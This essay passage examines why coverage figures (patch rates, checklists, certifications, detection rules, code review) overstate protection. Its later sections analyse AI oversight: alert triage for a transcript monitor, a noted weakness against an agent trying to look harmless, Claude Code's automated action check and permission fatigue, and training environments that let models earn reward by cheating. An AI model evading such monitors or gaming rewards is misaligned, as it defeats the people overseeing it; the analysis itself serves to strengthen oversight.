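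Team B's record looks achievable for vulnerabilities that attackers are already using, but optimistic for new ones. In the 2023 study, a team using EPSS would have fixed about 15% of vulnerabilities and reached 90% of those that attackers tried, slightly better than Team B. But that test included old vulnerabilities that attackers were already using, which are probably much easier to predict. When Martinuz and Ceravolo excluded anything already in CISA's catalogue, EPSS reached only 40%.

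A firm might also be tempted to measure its patching against CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. If it patched every vulnerability listed there, it could truthfully report 100% coverage of the catalogue. In December 2022, according to Jacobs and colleagues, that would have covered only 5.9% of the vulnerabilities that attackers were trying to exploit. Some of those attempts may have been harmless probes by researchers, and the catalogue may well contain the more serious cases. Still, it listed only about 0.5% of all published vulnerabilities.

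### How fast is fast enough?

A patch installed after a break-in counts towards the patch rate just as much as one installed before it, and there is little time to patch first. *Ties at the Top* reports that, of the vulnerabilities published in 2025, CISA added 92 to its catalogue within 30 days of publication, 70 of them in the first week, and another 40 over the following 180 days. So about 70% of these listings came in the first 30 days, and more than half came in the first week. In the first quarter of 2026, 75% came in the first 30 days. The attacks began before the listings, because CISA lists a vulnerability only once it knows of exploitation.

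Firms have historically been much slower than this. In 12 firms the Cyentia Institute followed, 69% of vulnerabilities were still open after 30 days, half after 90 days and 18% after a year. Those figures are from 2018, and patching may have become faster since. Even the US government's former deadlines for its own agencies, 15 days for critical vulnerabilities and 30 for high-severity ones, would have been too late for many of the 2025 listings.

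A late patch can still prevent a break-in, because attackers may start with a few victims and reach everyone else months later. A firm that patches on day 40 is protected from an attack on day 60. But attackers exploit some vulnerabilities before a patch exists, and faster patching can't prevent those attacks.

In *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' answers to security questionnaires with their insurance claims. Firms that said they patched high-severity vulnerabilities within seven days were about half as likely to have had an incident, but only 24% of firms said they did so. Firms that patch within a week are probably careful in other ways too, so the effect of patching alone may be smaller. The comparison is still better evidence than any patch rate, because it counts incidents and accounts for patching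 speed.

### When one gap is enough

Team A left 15 exploited vulnerabilities open and Team B left 5. It is tempting to conclude that Team B faces a third of the risk, but an attacker may need only one way in. If an attacker succeeds with each open vulnerability with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of a break-in with n of them open is

**1 − (1 − q)ⁿ**

When q is 1%, the chance of a break-in is 14% for Team A and 5% for Team B, so risk falls almost in proportion to the number of gaps. When q is 50%, the chance is above 96% for both teams, and even a team with one gap has a 50% chance. Real attempts are not independent, but the contrast holds. Closing most of the gaps helps a lot against attackers who try a few things and move on, but much less against a persistent attacker or anyone who can scan the whole internet for one particular flaw.

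Equifax, a US credit bureau, had this second kind of problem in 2017. Attackers entered through an online portal for consumer disputes and obtained personal information on at least 145.5 million people, according to *Data Protection* (2018), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). Fortune (2018), reporting on the GAO's findings, traced the breach to a single internet-facing web server with out-of-date software. Equifax's list of administrators who should receive vulnerability alerts was also out of date, according to TechTarget's *What the GAO Report missed about the Equifax data breach*. In a company with 10,000 servers, one unpatched server would lower the share of patched servers by only 0.01 percentage points, and it would not lower the share at all if it were missing from the company's inventory.

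Equifax had another control that could have limited the damage, a device that inspected network traffic for signs of an attack. The device needed a valid digital certificate to read encrypted traffic, but the certificate had expired, so that traffic passed through uninspected. GAO's report, in a passage that Shostack + Friends Blog reproduces, dates the expiry to about 10 months before the breach. According to Digital Guardian's *Lack of Knowledge, Visibility Contributed to Equifax Breach*, a congressional committee found that the certificate had been out of date for 19 months and that Equifax had let 324 certificates lapse, including 79 for monitoring business-critical domains. The attackers made about 9,000 queries and went unnoticed for 76 days. Staff found them soon after renewing the certificate.

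On a list of installed controls, Equifax's traffic inspection would have counted as covered throughout, like a home with a dead smoke alarm.

The criminals who attacked Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims and payments across the United States, exploited a missing security control. Andrew Witty, then chief executive of the company's parent, UnitedHealth Group, described the attack to the US Senate Finance Committee in May 2024. On February 12, the criminals used stolen credentials to log in to a portal that gave staff remote access to their desktops. The portal did not have multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code from a phone. The criminals moved through the network, copied data and, nine days later, launched ransomware that locked the company's systems.

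UnitedHealth's policy was to use multi-factor authentication on external systems, but Witty told senators that the company was still investigating why this server lacked it. The company paid a $22 million ransom and put the attack's total cost in 2024 at about $3.1 billion. The US Department of Health and Human Services later listed 192.7 million people as affected. Even a perfect patch rate would not have stopped the login, because the criminals had a working password.

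### Does partial multi-factor authentication help?

Microsoft researchers (Meyer and colleagues) estimated in 2023 that multi-factor authentication cut the risk of a single account being compromised by more than 99%. The benefit for a whole firm looks far smaller. Marsh McLennan reported that multi-factor authentication worked only when a firm used it for all remote logins, all administrator accounts and all critical data, and even then the firm was only 1.4 times less likely to suffer a successful attack than firms without it.

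These findings are compatible. The Microsoft estimate applies to accounts that have the control, so it resembles recall. A firm's risk also depends on every login that lacks the control and every attack that needs no password. If a firm protects 199 of its 200 remote login pages, its coverage is 99.5%, but a criminal with a stolen password that works on all of them can try each page until they find the unprotected one.

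Marsh McLennan's finding probably understates the benefit of partial use. Firms filled in the questionnaires themselves, and some may have overstated how broadly they used the control. A firm that protects only its administrators has made some attacks harder, even if its claims record doesn't show it. But for a control on entry points, the last few percentage points of coverage can prevent more break-ins than all the earlier ones, the reverse of what the field studies of software testing found.

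### Coverage claims for detection products

Firms also buy products that monitor their computers for signs of intrusion, and sellers often advertise how much of MITRE ATT&CK these products cover. ATT&CK is a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, such as stealing passwords from memory or deleting logs, which the non-profit MITRE Corporation compiles from real attacks. In a 2020 survey, 57% of security professionals said they used ATT&CK to judge how well their security products worked.

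*How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) compares the detection rules of three commercial products with the 191 techniques in the ATT&CK catalogue. Carbon Black's rules covered 55% of the techniques, Splunk's 52% and Elastic's 48%. Without the rules rated low or medium risk, which analysts are less likely to act on, each product's coverage dropped to 25% or 26%.

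A technique counts as covered if a product has at least one rule for it, even a very narrow one. One of Elastic's rules looks for email traffic on port 26, an unusual channel that a particular family of malware uses. The rule is labeled as detecting data theft over an "alternative protocol", a technique with many other forms that the rule would miss. Between 10% and 13% of the techniques had only one rule, while Carbon Black had 142 rules for a single technique. Adding a 143rd would leave its coverage unchanged even if the new rule caught a common attack, but one weak rule for a technique it didn't yet cover would raise coverage by half a percentage point.

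Full coverage isn't a sensible goal either. None of the three products had a rule for 53 of the techniques, often for good reason. Some techniques take place outside the customer's computers, for instance on social media, and others look so much like normal work that a rule would mostly produce false positives. A product that covered them would score higher but produce more alerts that are useless. Sigma, a large set of rules written by volunteers, reached 79% coverage, but it contained many low-importance rules, and its quality checks may be less uniform.

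Virkud and colleagues compared how the products label rules for the same threats, using 37 threats that at least two products named. The products often used different but reasonable labels. Two products could therefore detect the same behaviour but claim coverage of different techniques, and a firm comparing their coverage would find gaps that neither product had. The researchers did not run attacks against the products, so their results don't show which product detects more.

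## Do completed checklists and compliance records mean less harm?

Hospitals report the share of operations with a completed safety checklist, employers report the share of staff whose training is up to date, and standards bodies report how many firms hold a certificate. These are all coverage figures, and the evidence for them is often just a form that somebody filled in. Some of the checklists and standards probably prevent a good deal of harm, but a high completion rate is weak evidence of this, because people can tick a box without taking the step and firms that were already careful are more likely to have the paperwork.

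### Eight hospitals

Surgery is a useful first case because hospitals count deaths and complications. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the surgical team goes through aloud in three stages: before anaesthesia, before the first incision, and before the patient leaves the operating room. The team confirms, for example, the patient's identity, whether the patient has had antibiotics within the past hour, and whether the sponge count is complete.

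*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients who had surgery before eight hospitals adopted the checklist with 3,955 who had surgery afterwards. The hospitals ranged from a large medical centre in Seattle to a district hospital in Ifakara, Tanzania. Deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, and complications from 11.0% to 7.0%.

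The team also tracked six safety measures, including timely antibiotics and the sponge count. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57%. Completion rose as harm fell, but the link between the two is less clear in the figures for individual hospitals.

| Hospital | All six measures, before | All six measures, after | Complications, before | Complications, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
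| 1 | 94% | 94% | 11.6% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 4% | 55% | 7.8% | 6.3% |
| 3 | 31% | 51% | 13.5% | 9.7% |
| 4 | 67% | 64% | 7.5% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 21.4% | 5.5% |
| 6 | 1% | 18% | 10.1% | 9.7% |
| 7 | 47% | 92% | 12.4% | 8.0% |
| 8 | 0% | 52% | 6.1% | 3.6% |

Hospital 5 had by far the largest fall in complications, yet no patient there received all six measures either before or after the checklist was introduced. Staff almost never did the required airway assessment, so every patient failed the combined score. But the share of patients who got antibiotics on time rose from 30% to 96%, and the rate of surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%, enough to account for the whole drop in complications. The all-or-nothing completion score didn't show this improvement, but a score that weighted each step by the harm it prevents probably would have.

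At Hospital 1, complications fell by 40% although completion of the six measures was already high and didn't change. The checklist also required team introductions and briefings, which may have helped, but Haynes and colleagues could not measure them. Chance may have contributed too, since each hospital had only a few hundred patients in each period.

The study had no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist, so other improvements made at the same time could explain the fall in complications. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew they were being studied. The fall was still significant after adjustment for whether a data collector was in the room, which is somewhat reassuring. Haynes and colleagues also argue that background trends rarely move as fast as complications fell in this study, which took less than a year.

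### Checklists across Ontario

*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared surgical outcomes before and after hospitals across the province adopted checklists. The hospitals reported using them in nearly all operations. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, and neither change was statistically significant. The study covered 109,341 patients before adoption and 106,360 after, according to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, and was the largest of the 13 studies in that review.

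Even a study of this size can miss a small effect on deaths, because deaths are rare. If the true fall was from 0.71% to 0.65%, a study would need about 290,000 patients in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The Ontario data are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. A 20% fall would be worthwhile, and the checklists may have saved some lives even though the change wasn't statistically significant. But the data are hard to reconcile with a halving of deaths. For complications, the best case was a fall of about 10%, compared with 36% in the eight hospitals, and low statistical power can't explain a gap that large.

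Low statistical power is a much bigger problem for the smaller studies. Detecting a fall in deaths from 1.5% to 0.8% takes about 3,600 patients in each period. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes a UK study of only 965 orthopaedic operations, in which deaths went from 1.9% to 1.6% and complications from 8.5% to 7.6%. Neither change was statistically significant, but in a study that small, even a halving of deaths probably would not have been.

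Differences in the patients and the data may explain some of the gap. Ontario's hospitals started with a lower death rate, so they had fewer deaths to prevent. But complications fell from 10.3% to 7.1% in the high-income hospitals that Haynes and colleagues studied, so wealth alone doesn't explain why Ontario saw so little change. Ontario's figures also came from administrative records, which may leave out some infections that a full-time data collector would notice.

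The remaining explanation is that many teams completed the form without doing what it says. *Implementing a surgical checklist* (Levy, Senter and Hawkins, 2012) compared the records at a children's hospital with what surgical teams did. Staff documented the checklist as complete but often skipped items or carried them out poorly, which the paper attributes to how the hospital introduced it. *Compliance with the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* (Rydenfält, Johansson and Odenrick, 2013) found that the pause before the incision often went ahead without the whole team at a Swedish county hospital. *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, a review of 26 studies, reports that teams started the checklist in more than 90% of operations, but that observed completion varied widely. Performance was worst in the final part, before the patient leaves the room, at under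 50%.

Poor execution probably explains much of the Ontario result as well, but it is hard to be sure because Urbach and colleagues worked from records and could not see how teams used the checklist. Direct observation can also be unreliable. In *Methodology and bias in assessing compliance with a surgical safety checklist*, medical students and nurses who watched the pause before the incision recorded significantly different compliance on 10 of its 11 items.

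### Completed training and phishing emails

Employers often report the percentage of staff who have completed security training. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such training protects staff at UC San Diego Health, a large healthcare organisation. For eight months in 2023, its security team sent simulated phishing emails to 19,789 employees, randomly assigned to five groups. Employees who clicked on the link saw a training page if they were in one of four groups, or only an error message if they were in the fifth, the control group.

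Trained employees' click rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower on average. The choice of email mattered far more. About 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, compared with 31% for one about a change to the vacation policy. This supports the NIST guide's warning about phishing tests, and only a control group can separate the effect of training from the effect of an email that is easier to spot.

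The organisation also required every employee to take a longer course once a year. On average, 84% were up to date with it when a phishing email arrived. Employees who had finished the course within the past month clicked about as often as those who were overdue, so raising that share to 100% would probably do little to prevent clicks. This doesn't show that the course is worthless, because there was no control group that never took it, and the course also covers other security threats.

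The training pages had so little effect partly because few people read them. More than half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. But completing training did not always go with fewer clicks. For pages that only displayed advice, each additional session an employee had completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking on a later email. For interactive pages, which included questions, employees who had completed a session had 19% lower odds of clicking than those who had not.

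These differences may partly reflect who chose to finish. Ho and colleagues argue that if completers were simply more careful, those who finished the advice pages should also have done better, and they didn't. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because finishing an interactive page meant answering every question, which may have selected for more conscientious employees than scrolling to a button did. Only the comparison with the control group avoids this problem, and it shows the small effect.

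Earlier results were no better. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), which Ho and colleagues describe as covering 14,000 corporate employees over 15 months, half of the participants were eligible to see a voluntary training page after clicking on a phishing email. In that half, 801 people clicked on two or more of the emails, compared with 647 in the other half. A follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found that training could leave employees overconfident. Ho and colleagues note that its training reduced clicks a little, but no more than emails that only warned of consequences for failing again. The useful part of training may be the reminder that phishing exists, which a completion record doesn't measure.

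### Certified online shops

Businesses that accept payment cards have to comply with the card industry's security standard. For most online shops, this means filling in a questionnaire about themselves and passing a remote scan every quarter. A shop that passes gets a certificate to show its bank.

Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, built a fake online shop with 35 security flaws, 29 of which a remote scanner could in principle detect. They hired six scanning services, fixed only what each service told them to fix, and requested new scans until the shop passed. All six certified the shop with serious flaws still in place.

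| Scanning service | Flaws detected, out of 29 | Flaws left when certified |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
| Approved, $250 a year | 16 | 15 |
| Approved, $2,995 and $495 a year (two services, one scanning system) | 17 | 18 |
| Not approved, $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 |
| Not approved, $67 a month | 7 | 25 |

The coverage figure here would be the share of shops that had passed a scan, while recall ranged from 24% to 72%. None of the services noticed that the shop sent login details without encryption, or that flaws in both login pages would let an attacker send commands to the database. Some services detected that the database was open to the internet, which should mean automatic failure, but certified the shop anyway. The card industry has a strict rule on which vulnerabilities merchants must fix, but these services didn't enforce it.

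Some of the misses have good reasons. A scanner that probes a live shop too aggressively can disrupt it, and a remote scan can't check how a shop stores card numbers. The card industry relies on the questionnaire to cover storage, and usually requires on-site audits only for the larger merchants. A shop that wants only the certificate also has a reason to prefer a lenient scanner.

Rahaman and colleagues then ran a gentler scanner on 1,203 online shops and found that 86% had at least one violation that should have disqualified them. This rate is for online shops in general, so it isn't the share of certificates that were wrong. The study also didn't count break-ins, so it is much stronger evidence that certificates fail to show compliance than that compliance fails to reduce harm. The retailer Target was officially compliant when criminals stole details of 40 million cards in 2013, but one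 case can't show whether compliant shops suffer fewer thefts than others.

### Cyber Essentials

The best case for certification comes from Cyber Essentials, a UK government scheme that began in 2014. Its five basic controls are firewalls, secure settings, limits on user access, protection from malicious software, and prompt security updates. At the basic level, firms assess themselves and an outside body reviews their answers. At the higher level, called Cyber Essentials Plus, assessors also test a sample of each firm's systems.

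Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), commissioned by the UK government, reports that certified organisations made 80% fewer insurance claims in 2022 than uncertified organisations with the same policy. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) later gave a figure of 92%, which came from the company that provides the free insurance bundled with certification. The minister responsible said in a government speech that such data "prove" the scheme works.

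Technical tests also support the controls. Pye Tait Consulting cites research in which the five controls dealt with 99% of 200 vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet. In a later study of 20 small and medium-sized firms, the controls dealt fully with 69% of 137 vulnerabilities and partly with another 29%. These tests measure how many vulnerabilities the controls address when a firm has them in place. They don't measure what a certificate adds, and they don't count attacks.

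Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders, and 82% were confident that the controls had improved their protection. It used a survey instead of counting successful attacks because firms may rarely suffer one and may be reluctant to admit it. But the uncertified firms in its comparison survey also reported high confidence in their security, so confidence is poor evidence that certificates work. Pye Tait Consulting also warns that firms may overestimate how safe they are.

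Even if certificates greatly reduce risk for the firms that hold them, few firms do. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that only about 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations were certified in early 2024, fewer than 1%. That share depends heavily on which firms are counted, since most UK businesses are tiny. Among firms with at least 250 staff, it was 31%.

### Were the certified firms safer to begin with?

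A comparison of firms with and without a certificate is fair only if the two groups would otherwise have faced similar risks. Suppose that 1% of careful firms and 10% of careless firms make a claim each year, and that the certificate has no effect. If careful firms are much more likely to apply for one, certified firms could still have a much lower claim rate than uncertified firms.

| | Careful firms | Careless firms | Claims |
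|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 certified firms | 900 | 100 | 9 + 10 = 19 |
| 1,000 uncertified firms | 300 | 700 | 3 + 70 = 73 |

Certified firms make 74% fewer claims, and all of the difference could come from selection. But even if every certified firm were careful and every uncertified firm careless, selection alone would produce an 80% difference only if careless firms were at least five times as likely to claim. For a 92% difference, they would have to be more than 12 times as likely. Gaps that large are possible, but the certificate could have no effect only if they existed, so the insurance data are still meaningful evidence in its favour.

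The survey contains evidence that the scheme attracted firms already inclined to adopt its controls. Pye Tait Consulting asked certificate holders how far they would have adopted each control without the scheme, on a scale from 1 to 10, and the averages ranged from 8.4 to 9.2. Some firms probably overstated what they would have done. If the answers are roughly right, however, most of these firms would have had the controls anyway, so the low number of claims may be due to the controls, with little of it due to the certificate.

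Some firms had little choice about getting certified, which makes selection less of a worry. The most common main reason, given by 35%, was that government contracts required it. Firms that win government contracts may still differ from others in size or resources. In an NCSC case study, a large wealth management company asked its network of more than 2,800 independent businesses to get certified to Cyber Essentials Plus, and security incidents fell by about 80%. Self-selection is a less plausible explanation here because the company asked the whole network. But this was a before-and-after comparison, like the study of eight hospitals, and the company may have tightened its security in other ways at the same time.

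Certified firms may also claim less often on the free policy because they have other insurance. The free policy covers only £25,000, and some certified firms told Pye Tait Consulting that they already had larger policies elsewhere. If they claimed on those after an attack, the free policy's records would not include it, and certification would look more effective than it is, unless uncertified firms were just as likely to have other cover.

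The same doubt applies to other compliance data. Ho and colleagues cite a study of 7,089 Korean organisations in which those that spent more time on security training had fewer incidents. Selection effects may explain why correlations across organisations can look so much better than the results of randomised experiments on training.

### When staff can't complete the record without the step

In the children's hospital that Levy and colleagues studied, staff could record a checklist as complete without following it. Similarly, an employee can finish a page of training advice by clicking a button. An interactive page is harder to finish without reading because the employee has to answer questions first. The interactive format was also the only one in which people who finished did better afterwards, although this may partly reflect differences between those who finished and those who didn't.

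The more successful checklists also came with changes to the work itself. Before each hospital adopted the checklist, Haynes and colleagues told it where its care was falling short. A local investigator led the project. Three hospitals changed where patients received their antibiotics, because delays were common when staff gave them on the ward. Across all eight hospitals, the share of patients who got antibiotics on time rose from 56% to 83%. One large firm told Pye Tait Consulting that, through Cyber Essentials, it had noticed 500 to 600 computers near the end of their supported life that nobody would otherwise have been watching. A firm that already had the controls and only needed the certificate for a contract would have had much less to change.

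None of these studies varied such features one at a time, so it is unclear which matter most. Under their guidance on corporate compliance programmes, US prosecutors likewise consider whether a programme works in practice. Researchers could study part of that question using Cyber Essentials, which has two levels that require the same five controls, though only Plus includes independent tests of a firm's systems. If firms with Plus made far fewer claims than similar firms at the basic level, that would suggest that some self-assessed firms lack the controls they report. Researchers would need to match the firms carefully, because those that volunteer for the tests are probably the most confident of passing.

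## What happens when more is checked but reviewers' time stays fixed?

Wider coverage can lead a firm to catch fewer harms. An automated monitor can read twice as many transcripts if the firm pays for more computing, but people usually have to read its alerts, and their time is limited. Extra false alerts take up time that reviewers would have spent on real ones. People are also worse at spotting problems they rarely see. How many more harms the firm misses depends largely on how accurate the alerts are.

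### From 40 cases to 21

Suppose a monitor reads 1,000,000 transcripts a week, of which 100 are harmful. Its recall is 80% and its false positive rate is 0.1%, so it flags 80 harmful transcripts and about 1,000 harmless ones. Staff have time to read 540 of these 1,080 alerts. If they choose at random, they find about 40 of the 80 harmful transcripts.

The firm then extends the monitor to another 1,000,000 transcripts, all of them harmless, which adds about 1,000 false alerts. Staff still read 540 alerts, now out of 2,080, and find about 21 cases. The monitor covers twice as many transcripts with the same recall, but the firm catches about half as many harms. In the formula for risk reduction, this loss is a fall in s, the share of detections that someone acts on in time, from 50% to 26%.

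The number of cases found can fall even if the new surface contains some harm. When reviewers have no spare time and read alerts at random, they find a number of cases equal to the alerts they read multiplied by precision, the share of alerts that are real. Adding a surface therefore raises the total only if its precision is higher than that of the existing surfaces. If the second million transcripts included 50 harmful ones, the monitor would raise 2,120 alerts across both sets, of which 120 would be real, and staff would find about 31 cases. They would find 40 again only if the new transcripts included as many harmful ones as the old.

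### Ranking and precision

Staff can prioritize alerts instead of reading them at random. Suppose the monitor scores each alert and gives high scores to 60 of the 80 harmful transcripts and to a tenth of the false alerts. Staff read the high-scoring alerts first, then use their remaining time to read a random selection of the others. The firm could also reduce the false positive rate, though this might lower recall. The table shows how many harmful cases staff would find each week before and after the extension to harmless transcripts.

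| Monitor | Alerts before | Cases found before | Alerts after | Cases found after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, read at random | 1,080 | 40 | 2,080 | 21 |
| Original, high scores first | 1,080 | 68 | 2,080 | 63 |
| False positive rate of 0.05% | 580 | 74 | 1,080 | 40 |
| False positive rate of 0.02%, recall of 70% | 270 | 70 | 470 | 70 |

Ranking removes most of the loss. The rest falls on the harms that look least suspicious, because staff read 41% of the low-scoring alerts before the extension and only 15% after it. This is a weakness against an agent that tries to look harmless. The monitor in the last row has the lowest recall, but staff find the most cases with it after the extension because they can read everything it flags.

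Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports figures for this trade-off. Claude Code is the company's coding agent, and in auto mode an automated check decides whether each risky action may go ahead. A fast first stage flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage then re-examines the flagged actions. Together, the two stages flag only 0.4% of harmless actions but miss 17% of dangerous ones, though the 17% is an estimate based on only 52 real examples.

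In the product, these flags block actions automatically, so nobody has to read them all. But suppose staff had to review the flags from 100,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and had time to read only 540. The first stage alone would raise about 8,500 flags, and staff would find fewer than one of the dangerous actions on average. With both stages, there would be roughly 400 flags, so staff could read them all and would find about eight of the dangerous actions.

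### Rare things are easy to miss

These calculations assume that a reviewer who reads a real alert recognises it. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues tested a similar assumption by asking volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

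False alarms became less common as misses rose. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, interprets this mainly as a change in how much evidence people require before they report a target. Requiring more evidence for rare things is usually sensible, but it is dangerous when the rare thing is a weapon or a tumour. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute more of the misses to drifting attention. Some misses in laboratory searches are hasty responses, which people correct if they get the chance.

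Professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the mammograms read in that period showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in one sitting, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers missed during normal work.

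The second reading took place in a laboratory, so the two readings differed in setting as well as rarity. But radiologists presumably try at least as hard with real patients as in an experiment, so lower motivation is unlikely to explain the extra misses in the clinic.

A monitor reduces this problem because it selects which transcripts people see. In the example above, 1 in 10,000 transcripts is harmful, but about 1 in 14 alerts is real, falling to 1 in 26 after the extension. In the 2005 experiment, misses roughly doubled when targets became ten times rarer, so the change from 1 in 14 to 1 in 26 would probably matter much less than the lost reading time. Improving precision helps with both, since reviewers have fewer alerts to read and a larger share of them are real.

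Some kinds of harm could still be extremely rare among the alerts. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Reviewers who get plenty of practice with careless file deletions might likewise miss a rare alert about sabotage.

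Most of the remedies Wolfe's team tried in the laboratory did not work, but a short practice session seemed to help when targets were common and people learned whether each answer was right. There is some evidence that this also helps airport screeners.

### Reviewed code and discussed code

Software teams record how much code is reviewed and how involved the reviewers are. McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, compared the two in four releases of three open-source systems: Qt, a framework for building applications, and VTK and ITK, which process images. They counted the defects that developers fixed in each component (a directory of code) in the six months after release.

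The table, calculated from their counts, shows how many components had at least one such defect.

| Release | Components with every change reviewed | Other components |
|---|---|---|
| Qt 5.0.0 | 222 of 1,201 (18%) | 32 of 138 (23%) |
| Qt 5.1.0 | 131 of 1,175 (11%) | 56 of 162 (35%) |
| VTK 5.10.0 | 1 of 8 (13%) | 14 of 162 (9%) |
| ITK 4.3.0 | 20 of 125 (16%) | 4 of 93 (4%) |

Components with full coverage had many fewer defects in Qt 5.1.0, but not in the other three releases. After McIntosh and colleagues adjusted for features such as component size, earlier defects and the number of occasional contributors, higher coverage significantly predicted fewer defects in Qt 5.0.0 and VTK, but not in Qt 5.1.0 or ITK. Higher coverage probably has some benefit, but the benefit is far from consistent.

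To study participation separately, the team kept only the components with 100% coverage. Too few VTK components remained to analyse. In the other three releases, components had more defects when more of their changes went in without any comment from another person. Defects were also predicted by changes that only their own author approved in Qt 5.0.0, and by reviews faster than 200 lines an hour in Qt 5.1.0.

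McIntosh and colleagues estimate that low coverage goes with up to two extra defects in a component, and low participation with up to five. The estimates come from different sets of components and are rounded up, so they don't show that participation matters two and a half times as much as coverage. Low participation may also be a sign of wider neglect, since several Qt components with little discussion existed only to support older programs, and developers may have maintained them less carefully in general. Still, the results suggest that a coverage figure that counts silent approvals as reviews leaves out important information about participation. A longer version of the study, McIntosh's *An empirical study of the impact of modern code review practices*, also linked reviewers' expertise to later defects.

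### Users who approve almost everything

Claude Code originally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. This control had very high nominal coverage. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, put the figure at 97%.

Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users did reject 39% of the plans Claude proposed, although people can reject a plan as a matter of taste.

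Better evidence comes from an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop is consistent with fatigue, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

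The testers caught only six commands that the automated check allowed, so using both controls would have raised recall from 89.0% to 89.6% while interrupting people all day.

Anthropic used this study of its own product to justify making auto mode the default, so the results call for some caution. The testers worked in a test environment, and developers would probably look harder at a command that could delete their own work. Automated checks are also well suited to clear-cut dangers, and this one did somewhat worse on the 52 real examples. Even so, developers would have to be several times more vigilant than the testers to match the automated check. Anthropic still recommends that people review the actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

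Too many permission prompts can also reduce coverage by leading people to turn them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began in a mode that skips these prompts. Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were leading its engineers to bypass the checks altogether.

### Flags that Anthropic's reviewers dismissed

Reviewers can also dismiss a real alert as false. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) describes this happening with training environments, the tasks in which a model practises and earns rewards. Some environments are impossible to solve honestly or let the model earn the reward by cheating. Anthropic says such flaws contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour.

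By spring 2026, Anthropic was automatically reviewing all environments before and during training, but people had to judge each flag. The company was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and in April it froze all changes to them for about a month while it rebuilt the system. During the freeze, it flagged over 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after fixing them.

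In some cases, human reviewers dismissed correct flags as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The control covered every environment and detected these flaws, but it failed at human review. Anthropic doesn't report how often this happened or say that overwork caused it. Seeing many false flags could reasonably have led reviewers to doubt later ones, but they may also have lacked clear rules. The company is addressing both possibilities by tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and trying to make the flags more precise.

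### Twice the output, no more reverts

If overloaded reviewers let more bad work through, the effect should be visible after a sudden jump in output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The company counted pull requests, or sets of code changes submitted for review. By April 2026, the monthly average per active developer had risen from 21 to 44.

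The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, which changed review a great deal.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The amount of careful attention seems to have stayed fixed, much like the 540 alerts in the example. A company that counted both kinds of review could have reported high coverage throughout.

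Yet the share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes fell slightly. In the week or two after an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. This counts against the idea that doubling reviewers' load must let a larger share of bad work through. The automated reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for. AI may also have written code no worse than before, or the silent approvals and skipped reviews may have replaced human reviews that had seldom caught much. The study doesn't show which of these explanations is right. If the first is, the company had added review capacity, which the example rules out.

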